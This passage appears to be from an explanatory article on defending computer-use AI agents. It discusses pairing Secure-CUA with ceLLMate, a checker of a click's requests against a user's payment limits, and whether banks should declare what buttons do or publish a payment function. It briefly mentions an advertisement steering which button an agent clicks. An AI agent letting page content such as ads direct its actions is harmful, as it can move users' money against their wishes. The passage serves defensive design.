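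Combining two systems could cover more of these cases. Choudhary and colleagues regard ceLLMate, which checks the requests that clicks send to a website, as complementary to their design. Secure-CUA could prevent an advertisement from determining which button the agent clicks, and ceLLMate could then check the resulting payment against the user's limit. Neither group tested the two together. On a website, the combination would use a description of the site's requests instead of the app's declaration, and somebody would have to write that description too.

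All of these ways to learn what a click does need information from whoever runs the software. A bank that declared the payee and amount behind each button would have done much of the work of publishing `pay`, and the agent might do better to call that function instead of using the screen. Declarations may still be an easier first step for the bank, because it can add them to its existing app, keep its login and confirmation screens, and avoid opening a new way to move money.
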